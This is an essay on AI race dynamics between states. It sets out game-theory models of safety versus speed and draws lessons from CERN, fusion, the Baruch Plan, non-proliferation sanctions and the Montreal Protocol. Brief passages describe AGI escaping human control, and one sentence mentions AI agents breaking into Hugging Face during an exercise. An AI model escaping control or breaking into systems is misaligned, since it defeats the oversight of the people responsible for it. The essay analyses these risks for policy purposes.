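An older model treats safety as a matter of degree. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modelled several teams that could each give up some safety to go faster. They found that adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can make an AI disaster more likely, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that the danger can also grow as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

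*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a more general version of the model with two states. When both know each other's capability and the better performer always wins, the result matches that of the earlier model. The leader's level of safety equals its lead in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Safety is the chance that the winner's technology works without a disaster. Enmity also runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 a state regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

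Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. If enmity is 0.9, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 / 0.9, which leaves a 67% chance of disaster if it wins. If enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 40%. Doubling the lead to 0.6 halves the risk to 33% when enmity is 0.9 and removes it when enmity is 0.5.

The same formula suggests why extra racers can be dangerous. If each team's capability is a random point on the same scale, the average gap between the best two teams is a third of the scale with two teams and a sixth with five. With a closer rival, the leader has more reason to cut corners. So a capable country that stays out of an agreement between the United States and China would also make both countries more tempted to break the rules.

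Emery-Xu and colleagues also allow for luck, so that the better performer does not always win. They call the importance of a small lead the race's decisiveness, m, and calculate the chance that state 1 beats state 2 as

e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)),

where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' performances. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10, and 99% if m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a little less safety then buys a much better chance of winning.

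Decisiveness also determines whether knowing a rival's capability makes a race more dangerous. Two states that can see each other's capability may find they are far apart and relax, or find they are close and take drastic risks to win. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, open information is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. The warning from Armstrong and colleagues therefore seems to apply mainly to races that a small lead would decide.

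Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two Cold War races. The Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, which showed the Americans that they were slightly behind, and they hurried their own satellite into orbit within four months. Soviet leaders also boasted about their long-range missiles but kept the real numbers secret. The US Air Force believed that it was far behind, and the country rushed to build missiles, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases show that both reactions can happen, but one example of each is weak evidence for a model, and the researchers chose them to illustrate it.

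Nobody knows how decisive a race to AGI would be. If a lead of a few months would be decisive, an inspection report that two countries were level could make both more nervous. This suggests that inspectors should still check compliance with the rules, but not publish a ranking of the countries.

The loser of a race can also cause a disaster, such as during a test. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states then invest less in safety, because caution slows each state down while part of the benefit goes to its rival. In the version of their model where states don't know even their own capability, if winner and loser matter equally and enmity is 0.9, safety falls to 55% of the level it would reach if only the winner could cause harm. AI development seems to fit this case rather well, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an exercise.

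### Does racing serve a country's own interests?

Abraham and colleagues leave readers to choose values for A, B and c. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that realistic values make racing a bad choice even for a selfish country that would probably win. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if only the other races, and then make two corrections.

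The score for mutual racing falls from 2 to 1 because haste makes a catastrophe more likely in five ways. AGI might escape human control. People might use an obedient AGI to seize power, or a frightened rival might start a war to stop AGI from being built. Rapid change might break down institutions one after another, or people might hand so many decisions to machines that they could no longer take them back. Alignment, the technical work of making AI do what its designers intend, directly removes only the danger that AGI escapes control. If, for illustration, each of the five had an independent 3% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 14%, and perfect alignment would reduce it only to about 11%.

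Supporters of racing argue that safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to work with, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers get half as much time with each generation of systems before a stronger one replaces it. Competition would also push companies to use their AI systems to build better AI, leaving less AI labour for safety research. This reply is persuasive as long as people can use the extra time, which requires them to keep building and studying powerful systems at a slower pace.

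The other correction lowers the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because reaching AGI first may not bring lasting dominance. A country might have to be many generations ahead of its rivals to secure that dominance, and they could steal its models or sabotage its data centres first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report a general belief that AI companies have reached only level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 would keep out the best-resourced states.

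A score of 3 for racing alone is halfway between the 4 that would make the game a prisoner's dilemma and the 2 that would make it a coordination game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion that racing is no longer the dominant choice is strictly correct, but with their numbers racing is never the worse choice. It ties with restraint, 3 to 3, if the rival holds back and beats it, 1 to 0, if the rival races, so a leader with any doubt about the other side would still race.

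Their case would be stronger if they also applied their argument about risk to a country that races alone. They lower the score only where both countries race, yet a country that neglects safety while its rival is careful also makes a catastrophe more likely. If the lone racer's score fell below 3, the game would become a coordination game, in which a country that trusts its rival does better by holding back.

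Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a country that races helps convince its rival that racing is necessary. The r in the RAND example would then depend partly on the country's own actions, and a government that treated a race as inevitable could cause one.

### Is China racing?

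Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors are technology companies, which stand to gain from lighter regulation. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the US government has been racing consistently, since it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out that governments were investing little in frontier systems, that researchers still moved between countries, and that anyone could download many of the leading models.

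This evidence is weaker than it looks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also co-wrote the later paper with one other author, and both papers rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh, so they shouldn't count as independent findings. Government spending is a poor guide when companies do most of the work, and a secret programme would leave few public signs. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

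The claim that China's government has decided to race to superintelligence lacks good public evidence, but the evidence wouldn't reassure an American official who already suspects it, and suspicion may be enough to drive a race. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a post on a personal blog, argues that claims about the benefits of reaching AGI first can drive a race even if they are false, as long as decision-makers believe them. The post contrasts AGI with overfishing, where everyone can see the stocks collapse and cheating yields less each year as the fish run out. A lead in AI might grow instead, and rivals can't easily see the dangers building up inside each other's laboratories. It also acknowledges that fear of losing control could turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

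Leaders on both sides would have to share that fear. In the RAND example, suppose a worried government puts the shared danger at 15 while its sceptical rival puts it at 5. The worried government would prefer restraint if it could count on its rival to do the same. But the rival sees a gain of 12 and a danger of only 5, so it races, and the worried government, knowing this, races too. An expected penalty of 8 on any racer would give both governments a reason to hold back, even if neither changed its view of the danger. The sceptical government would then choose restraint if it was more than 80% sure that the other would hold back, and the worried one if it was more than about 27% sure.

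## Were the incentives to go it alone weaker in nuclear research?

Some proposals for international AI development take CERN, the European physics laboratory, as their model. One objection is that governments had less reason to go it alone in nuclear research than they do in AI. In the terms of the RAND model, they had less to lose by coming second. But nuclear research covers very different activities. Governments pooled their work on fundamental physics, cooperated unevenly on civil nuclear energy, and raced to build nuclear weapons.

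### Why states share CERN

CERN dates from 1954 and lies on the Swiss-French border near Geneva. It builds large machines that smash particles together so physicists can study what matter is made of. Its founders mainly wanted to pool money for research that no single European country could afford, as the CERN physicist Jurgen Schukraft explained in *CERN, a working example of global scientific collaboration* (2004). They also hoped to stop scientists from emigrating and to rebuild trust between countries that had just been at war. By 2004 CERN cost about 1 billion Swiss francs a year, an average of 50 million for each of its 20 members.

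Suppose twelve states split the 120 cost of a laboratory, so that each pays 10. Each gets 30 in value from it, half from reading its published results and half from taking part, which includes training students and winning contracts for local firms. A member therefore gains 20 overall. If it left and built the same laboratory alone, it would lose 90. If it left and only read the published results, it would gain 15, which is less than it gains as a member. But if the published results were worth 25 of the 30, it would gain more by leaving and reading them.

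A CERN member is therefore tempted to stop paying, but has little reason to race ahead. The few members that left, Yugoslavia in 1961 and Spain in 1969, did so mainly to save money, and Spain later rejoined. CERN also doesn't try hard to keep outsiders away. Schukraft reports that about a third of the physicists who used it in 2004 came from non-member states. Cuba had joined one experiment by contributing 45,000 francs, though the experiment cost about 150 million francs to build. Members lose little by letting outsiders in, because another country's discovery of a new particle doesn't weaken their armies or take customers from their companies.

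The founders also left out the subjects that countries were most tempted to pursue alone. CERN's convention restricts it to fundamental research with no military applications, as the historian Barbara Hof notes in *Fusion Divided* (2024). The blogger Konrad Seifert claims that the United States supported a laboratory without reactors partly to slow the spread of nuclear weapons in Europe. He calls his account a patchwork of inferences, so it is weak evidence about American motives.

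### The fusion laboratory Europe didn't build

CERN soon considered fusion, which had larger potential benefits. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as happens in the sun and in hydrogen bombs. In the early 1950s Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union studied it in secret, mainly for weapons but also in the hope of building power stations. In 1958 they began to publish some of this work.

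In May 1958, John Adams, who led the construction of CERN's biggest accelerator, and CERN's director drew up a plan with Euratom, a new nuclear energy community of six European states. They proposed a joint study that might recommend a European fusion centre. Britain, which belonged to CERN but not to Euratom, led the opposition. It also knew more about fusion than any other CERN member, so it had the most to lose by sharing. France and Italy, which were behind, wanted to collaborate.

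At the end of June, CERN's governing council agreed only to a study group that would review the field, do no research and bind nobody. An adviser to the British delegation admitted privately that others might see the delegation's efforts as "sabotage" of French and Italian interests. A week after the council's decision, Britain and the United States signed a defence agreement that restored their nuclear partnership.

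Hof emphasizes British opposition, which she traces to Britain's privileged partnership with the United States and to hopes of profitable civilian uses. Her archival evidence for June 1958 is good, but hopes of a quick profit explain less of what followed. At a United Nations conference that September, fusion researchers learned that they had largely duplicated each other's work and that nobody was close to a working reactor. If the prospect of profit had been the main obstacle, this disappointment should have made sharing easier. Yet the study group's spring 1959 report did not propose a joint laboratory, and CERN soon withdrew its support.

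By then CERN's managers were also wary of a field with commercial and strategic importance, and some physicists feared that it would take money and staff from particle research. The science was so immature that no one knew which machine was worth building together. Governments had only partly relaxed military secrecy, and still withheld work on fusion with lasers and particle beams because it was too close to weapons physics. National hopes for the technology largely explain why the project began so weakly, but only partly explain why it ended without a laboratory.

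Britain built its own fusion laboratory at Culham, near Oxford. By 1970 its atomic energy authority had concluded that closer collaboration was becoming important, because the next experiments needed very large equipment. Britain joined the European Community in 1973 and later hosted the Joint European Torus, a shared fusion machine that first ran in 1983. Like particle physics, fusion had become expensive and its payoff remained distant, and governments shared the work.

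### Civil nuclear power

The first country to open a nuclear fission power station gets electricity and perhaps some export orders, but it can't stop its neighbours from building their own, so being first has only modest value. European governments jointly supported two experimental reactors in the late 1950s, Halden in Norway and Dragon in Britain.

The stronger temptation to go it alone came from the link between civil nuclear energy and weapons. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. In 1957 the CIA warned that a country with fairly large reactors and processing facilities would need relatively little extra investment to start a weapons programme. Britain tried to limit how much it shared with other Europeans, especially on enrichment and weapons design. The motive for secrecy in civil nuclear energy was therefore partly commercial, but much of it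 had to do with weapons.

### The bomb in 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had a detailed plan for giving them up. A committee led by the officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants among several countries. A state that seized the plants on its own soil would gain little, because its rivals could seize the plants on theirs. Enforcement would depend more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to a Los Alamos National Laboratory history.

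Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations that June, made it much harsher. His Baruch Plan promised "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, which no country could veto. The Soviet Union would have to open its uranium resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would keep its bombs until the last stage. The Soviets countered with a plan that required the Americans to destroy their bombs within three months and left each country to punish its own violators. In December ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The commission dissolved in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957, as Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026)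 recounts.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that the plan would probably have failed even with better diplomacy. Many American officials saw the bomb as a "winning weapon" that could make up for a smaller army and strengthen their diplomacy. They also expected to keep their monopoly for years, and one war plan assumed it would probably last until 1956. Stalin committed to building a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and historians doubt that he would have accepted any form of international control. The two countries were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran.

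Each step towards control favoured one side. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union could bargain only with its secrecy about its research and uranium. The plan required it to give up both secrets before the Americans decided whether to proceed. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb.

Harsher penalties could not have saved the Baruch Plan. Penalties deter members from cheating, but Stalin preferred not to join, so the plan failed the participation constraint. The threat of punishment may even have made membership less attractive to him, since Soviet officials expected the United States to dominate the body that would impose it. Zaidi and Dafoe also think Baruch put too much effort into abolishing the veto, because other states could still respond to a violation, even by going to war, whatever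 the Security Council decided.

This is only one episode, and historians know less about the Soviet side, but both governments clearly badly wanted bombs of their own. Several American generals even favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting one. The American monopoly brought less advantage than expected. It lasted only four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and it never gave the United States permanent dominance. Secretary of State James Byrnes had already found in 1945 that the bomb wasn't helping him negotiate with the Soviets. But governments made their decisions before they could know this, and leaders in an AI race would have to do the same.

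### What made the bomb less tempting later

Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state has a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after an attack. Suppose each of a state's weapons has a 10% chance of surviving an enemy's first strike, independently of the others. With 20 weapons, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. With 50 weapons, it is over 99%. If the threat of losing one city is enough to deter its enemy, a state that already has 50 weapons gains very little from another 50.

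The superpowers kept building past that point, and the number of nuclear weapons grew from under 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. One possible reason is that a rival can raise the number of weapons needed to reach the plateau. If more accurate missiles cut each weapon's chance of survival to 1%, 50 weapons give only a 39% chance that at least one survives. Fear and rivalry between military services presumably mattered too. Britain, France and China fit the theory better, since each kept no more than a few hundred weapons for decades.

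Cost discouraged other countries. A state that knows how to build a bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are expensive. One historian estimates that the Soviet programme cost more than the American one. Countries that already had an American promise of defence, such as West Germany and Japan, would have gained less safety from a bomb of their own, and building one could have put their alliances with the United States at risk.

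The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave such countries a further reason to hold back. States without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return they got access to civil nuclear technology and the nuclear powers' promise to work towards disarmament. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviets would use inspectors as industrial spies. But they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they had no secret bomb, because the Soviets would then have less reason to attack.

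In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, whereas nine have them today. It is hard to say how much of the difference is due to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and how much to alliances, cost or the threat of sanctions. The treaty is also a poor precedent for persuading those in the lead to stop, because five countries had already tested bombs when it was signed and it let them keep their weapons.

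### Comparing AI with the nuclear cases

The table is a rough guide. Its entries for nuclear weapons describe the Cold War, and its entries for AI describe frontier systems today.

| | Particle physics | Civil nuclear power | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial return to the leader | Very small | Moderate | Very small | Large |
| Value of further capability | New knowledge, mostly shared | Limited by demand for power | Levels off once retaliation is secure | No obvious limit yet |
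| Main owners | States | States and power companies | States | Companies |
| Ease of copying | Easy, through publications | Hard, because it needs plants | Hard, because it needs uranium or plutonium | Easy for a finished model, which still needs chips |
| Visibility | High | High, but the purpose can be unclear | High for tests and missile sites, low for early research | High for big data centres, low for the work inside |
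| Danger to the developer | Small | Accidents | Accidents and retaliation | Accidents and loss of control |

AI seems to differ most from the shared laboratories in its commercial return. Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter was many times CERN's annual budget in 2004. Investors expect customers to pay for AI, whereas nobody expected customers to pay for the discovery of a new particle. Companies can therefore raise the large sums that frontier AI requires from private investors, without having to pool resources.

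Private ownership makes restraint harder to organise in AI than it was in nuclear research. States controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, so a government that wanted to stop could have closed its own programme. Zaidi and Dafoe expect companies to continue advancing AI whatever governments do. That claim seems too strong if a government is willing to seize chips or close data centres, though it would first have to overcome resistance from powerful firms.

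Copying can weaken the temptation to race by shortening the leader's advantage. Soviet spies obtained information from the American bomb project, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translated official American report on it, but Soviet scientists still needed until 1949 to produce the bomb material and test a weapon. Someone who steals a finished AI model could run it almost immediately, given enough chips. A lead in AI may therefore be shorter than a lead in nuclear weapons, and so less valuable. But easy copying also helps thieves and those outside an agreement, which makes the agreement harder to uphold.

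Nuclear activity is easier to observe than AI development, which favours nuclear agreements, but the size of this advantage depends on the period. Nuclear tests and missile sites became easier to monitor once satellites existed. In the 1940s, American officials knew so little about the Soviet programme that its first test surprised most of them.

### Telling military from civilian uses

An agreement is harder to design when inspectors can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, because they then need to look more closely. If the armed forces and the economy also use the technology almost everywhere, a close look may reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. Political scientists who rated 24 weapons technologies on these two difficulties found that states could usually cope with one of them, but almost never with both.

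A reactor programme can hide work on a bomb, but reactors and enrichment plants are separate from most other industries and military bases, so an inspector who visits them learns little about a country's tanks, aircraft or factories.

Both difficulties were present with satellites, and the United States and the Soviet Union failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits for weapons that destroy them. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to sabotage it. By then both armed forces relied on satellites for so many purposes that close inspections seemed too dangerous. Long-range missiles became easier to control. Talks on freezing them failed in 1964, when the Soviets used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos and looked quite different from space launchers, and the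 two sides agreed on limits.

AI probably has both difficulties. The same model can help a hospital or an army, and companies and armed forces are using AI in more of their work. Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles and modern biotechnology also belong to this group. The ban on biological weapons is the only real exception to the absence of arms control agreements in the group, and it lacks effective verification. This record is discouraging, but deciding which technologies count as hard to distinguish takes judgement, and bad relations between the superpowers also hurt the satellite talks.

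A cap on compute would avoid part of the problem, because it would apply to every large training run. Inspectors would need to know how big a run is, but not whether the finished model is for civilian or military use. They would still have to enter buildings full of commercial and military secrets. A cap would make cheating easier to define but more tempting, because countries would give up civilian benefits as well as military ones.

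### Arguments in both directions

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that this civilian value rules out AI disarmament altogether. They reason that a country that gives up nuclear weapons can spend the money on housing or schools, whereas a country that gives up advanced AI also gives up medicines, inventions and wealth. Their argument is strong against a permanent ban, but weaker against a cap that leaves existing systems in use or safety rules that delay new ones by a few months. Even a cap, though, would require governments to give up some money, whereas nuclear arms control saved them money.

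They also see a reason for hope that nuclear weapons didn't offer. A country can give its rival an AI model and still have the model, whereas giving away a bomb leaves it with one fewer. Sharing could therefore shrink the advantage of coming first while requiring a country to give up very little. In the RAND example, a country racing against a restrained rival gained 12 and lost 5. If sharing raised the value of coming second from 40 to 85, with coming first still worth 100, the better chance of winning would be worth only 0.2 × 15, or 3. That is less than the 5 lost by racing, so restraint would be better.

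For this to work, the other side has to believe that it will get the best model and not an inferior copy. It also needs enough chips to run the model, and sharing chips, unlike sharing software, leaves the giver with fewer. Goldstein and Salib note that a country with 10,000 times less computing power would gain little from having the same model, so they propose a joint laboratory and a roughly equal split of the compute used to run its systems.

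Nuclear research and AI also differ in the danger to the developer, and such danger can turn a race into a coordination game. Before the first atomic test in 1945, scientists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and were confident enough in the result to go ahead. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for an AI system far more capable than people. Zaidi and Dafoe think accidents are likely to be harder to manage with AI than with bombs or power stations, because AI systems are complex and adaptive.

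A danger restrains leaders only if they believe in it. After Hiroshima, everyone could see what an atomic bomb did to a city, and governments still built thousands of them. The danger of losing control of AI is more theoretical, so leaders can dismiss it more easily. But an uncontrolled AI system could harm its maker from the start, whereas the bomb mainly threatened other countries' cities, at least until those countries could retaliate. A convincing demonstration of the danger from AI might therefore restrain leaders more than Hiroshima did.

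### Where the claim holds

Incentives to go it alone were clearly weaker in fundamental physics than they are in AI. CERN's members faced high costs, published their results and had almost nothing to gain by racing each other. The incentives were probably also weaker in civil nuclear power, although commercial hopes and the link with weapons limited what governments would share.

In the 1940s, the incentives to develop nuclear weapons alone were no weaker than those for AI today. Both superpowers thought a bomb of their own was worth more than any agreement on offer, even though it had almost no commercial value. By the 1970s the temptation was much weaker for most countries without the bomb, because alliances, inspections and the promise of civil technology had changed what they stood to gain. AI offers a large commercial prize as well as a military one, so governments would probably need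 to change the incentives at least as much, and do so before the leaders in AI have what they are racing for.

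## What have sanctions and trade penalties achieved in earlier agreements?

Alliances and inspections made nuclear weapons less tempting after the 1960s, but the United States also threatened to punish countries that tried to build them. From the mid-1970s, Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries that broke nonproliferation norms. The United States later sanctioned Pakistan, North Korea and Iran, among others. Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, and Iran kept enriching uranium. Sanctions appear to fail if we look only at these three cases.

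### Deterring nuclear programmes before they start

The political scientist Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that such cases are misleading. He compiled a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, analysed a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in detail. He found that since the late 1970s sanctions have not stopped nuclear programmes already under way, but the threat of sanctions has deterred countries from starting them. The threat works on countries that depend on the United States for their economy or security. Only insulated, inward-looking governments went ahead, so the sanctions the United States imposed fell on the countries least likely to give in.

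Counting only the sanctions that were imposed can badly distort the record. In a hypothetical case, ten countries each value a nuclear bomb at 20. Eight depend on the United States and would lose 50 if it sanctioned them, while two have few ties to it and would lose 5. If all ten are sure that sanctions would follow, the eight never start a weapons programme, and the other two start one and continue it under sanctions. A historian who looked only at those two cases would find that sanctions never worked, although the threat of them had deterred the other eight countries.

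The timing is consistent with sanctions having deterred countries from seeking the bomb. Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did so between then and 2014, according to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), in *ISSF Roundtable XI-9*, reviewed the book in which Miller developed his argument and found his evidence on sanctions convincing. But two of the reviewers raised other possible explanations. Julia Macdonald points out that countries selling nuclear equipment formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the mid-1970s, which made a bomb harder to build whether or not anyone feared sanctions. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. He argues that if the Americans had let their allies have the bomb, the Soviets would have done the same for theirs, so the two superpowers had reason to work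 together to stop other countries from getting it.

Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* is more sceptical. It reviews American efforts in the 1970s to keep Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan from making nuclear fuel, and finds little ground for optimism. But all four cases began before Congress passed its main sanctions laws, so they are weaker evidence of what a firm threat can do. Miller seems right about the direction of the effect, though nobody can say exactly how many programmes the threat of sanctions prevented.

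### South Korea, Taiwan and North Korea

In 1970 the United States began to cut its forces in South Korea from 70,000 to 44,000 and told its allies to take more responsibility for their own defence (Engelhardt 1996). South Korea's government started a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, surprised American officials, according to the Korea Economic Institute, and they began to worry that one country after another would build nuclear weapons. They warned South Korea that it could lose loans for its power reactors and damage the alliance. South Korea cancelled the purchase of the French plant in early 1976.

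Taiwan yielded more slowly. It dismantled its plutonium work under American pressure in the late 1970s, and closed a research reactor in 1988 after a scientist who spied for the CIA revealed that the weapons programme was continuing. Hersman and Peters conclude in *Nuclear U-Turns* that Taiwan mainly lost the capability to build a bomb, whereas South Korea mainly changed its intentions.

Both governments may have started their programmes because the American threat was not yet firm. In the example above, a dependent country that put the chance of sanctions at only 30% would start, because it would expect to lose 15 and hoped to gain 20. If American officials then convinced it that the chance was 80%, it would expect to lose 40 and would stop. Miller's (2014) doctoral dissertation similarly concludes from Taiwan and Pakistan that a credible threat can halt an existing programme if the country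 depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk. The United States did not keep up such a threat against Pakistan. It cut off aid in 1979, restored it in 1981 when it wanted help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and cut it off again in 1990, eight years before Pakistan tested its bombs.

South Korea and Taiwan also stood to lose much more than trade. American soldiers helped protect South Korea from North Korea, which had invaded it in 1950. If they had left, South Korea could have lost more security than nuclear weapons would have added.

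North Korea had no American protection to lose. It froze its plutonium production for eight years under a 1994 agreement, which collapsed after North Korea secretly began to enrich uranium. It tested its first bomb in 2006. The UN Security Council drastically tightened sanctions in 2016 and 2017, and South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's exports fell by about 86% in 2018, yet North Korea kept its weapons. By then, complying meant giving up bombs that it already had and saw as its protection against invasion, and trade with China helped it survive the sanctions.

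### What Iran has paid

Iran has suffered some of the heaviest sanctions of any country. In 2012 the United States and Europe began their toughest measures against its oil and banks. In 2015 the US Treasury secretary, Jack Lew, said that Iran's economy was 15% to 20% smaller than it would have been if it had kept growing at its pre-2012 rate, and that it had lost more than $160 billion in oil revenue. Lew was defending his government's policy, and Iran's own economic mismanagement presumably accounts for some of the shortfall, but even half of his estimate would be a large penalty.

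In July 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment, and wider inspections, in return for sanctions relief. This agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), is a partial exception to Miller's finding that sanctions don't stop programmes already under way. Sanctions got Iran to limit its enrichment but not to end it, and Iran agreed only because it got relief in exchange.

The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits a year later. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* describes a procedure called snapback, which France, Germany and Britain started on 28 August 2025. Once a participant reports a violation, the old UN sanctions return after 30 days unless the Security Council votes to keep them suspended. Any permanent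 member can veto a resolution to keep them suspended, but none can use its veto to protect a violator by blocking the sanctions. Bernard Baruch had proposed abolishing the veto for the same purpose in 1946.

UN sanctions on Iran returned on 28 September 2025. They include an embargo on goods and services for the nuclear and missile programmes and restrictions on dealings with connected banks, according to *Iran* (2025), from the Polish research institute OSW. Manila Bulletin's *UN imposes snapback sanctions on a hungrier, poorer and more anxious Iran* (2025) reports that they also froze Iranian assets abroad and halted arms deals. But Russia and China declared the restored sanctions void, so their automatic return did not ensure enforcement. Iran also said it would suspend a weeks-old arrangement to restart cooperation with IAEA inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran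 to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. A penalty can therefore make later cheating harder to detect if the punished country shuts out inspectors.

Iran's economic figures since the end of February 2026 reflect the effects of both sanctions and war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran that month, and an American naval blockade later cut Iran's crude oil exports to almost nothing.

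| Estimate | Change in Iran's output |
|---|---|
| IMF forecast for 2026, made in January, before the war | +1.1% |
| IMF forecast for 2026, made in April | −6.1% |
| IMF forecast for 2026, made in October | −7.6% |
| Institute of International Finance forecast, year to March 2027 | −9% |
| Official figure, late March to late June 2026, on a year earlier | −10.1% |

The IMF figures come from Iran International's *Araghchi, Omani counterpart discuss Hormuz in Muscat* and Trend's *IIF expects Iran's economy to contract by 9% in 2026/2027*, and the official figure comes from The Straits Times' *Iran's economy contracts by more than 10% during US war*. The UN sanctions had already returned when the IMF made its January forecast, so the cut of 7.2 percentage points by April mostly reflects the war. Sanctions could still have done serious damage even though the IMF expected small growth in January,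 because an economy that sanctions have already shrunk can grow a little and still be far smaller than it would have been without them.

Even this combination may not change Iran's policy. The Institute of International Finance, an association of banks, thinks economic pressure alone is unlikely to force major concessions, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran economy to shrink 9% in 2026-27 as oil exports fall* (2026). Decades of sanctions have led Iranian traders to build alternative networks, and the country's leaders have repeatedly accepted hardship when they thought their survival was at stake. The institute adds that Tehran would need to be confident that accepting limits would bring lasting relief.

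Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that a threat deters a country only if it expects to escape punishment by complying. Iran has reasons to doubt that it would. Iraq dismantled its banned weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but the sanctions stayed and an invasion followed in 2003. Libya gave up its programmes in 2003, and eight years later the United States supported the air campaign that overthrew its leader. Iran itself lost its sanctions relief in 2018 despite evidence that it was keeping its nuclear agreement.

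The dependent country would lose 50 from sanctions. If it thinks sanctions are 80% likely when it builds a bomb and 40% likely even when it doesn't, building adds only 0.4 × 50 = 20 to its expected loss. That equals the value of the bomb, so the threat no longer deters it. An AI agreement would have the same weakness if a country expected its rival to keep up trade restrictions however well the country complied.

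### The Montreal Protocol's trade rules

Nuclear sanctions punish a country for what it builds, while the Montreal Protocol of 1987 also penalised countries for not joining. Its members agreed to cut their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons, gases that damage the ozone layer. To prevent factories in non-member countries from taking over the business that members gave up, members agreed to stop buying the gases from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and to stop selling to them from 1993. They also restricted imports from non-members of goods that contained the gases, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

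In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that these restrictions made joining the better choice once enough others had joined. For example, suppose that in a group of ten countries, trade with each of the other nine is worth 1 to a country, members don't trade with outsiders, and the treaty's limits cost a member 3. Members and outsiders alike benefit from everyone else's cuts, so that benefit doesn't affect the decision to join.

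| Others that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 − 3 = 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 − 3 = 6 | 0 |

A country does better outside the treaty if fewer than six others have joined, and better inside if more than six have. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one where every country joins and one where none does. To get past the tipping point, the negotiators specified that the treaty would take effect only once at least 11 states or groups, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Early members could then be sure that they wouldn't give up trade for a treaty that few others joined.

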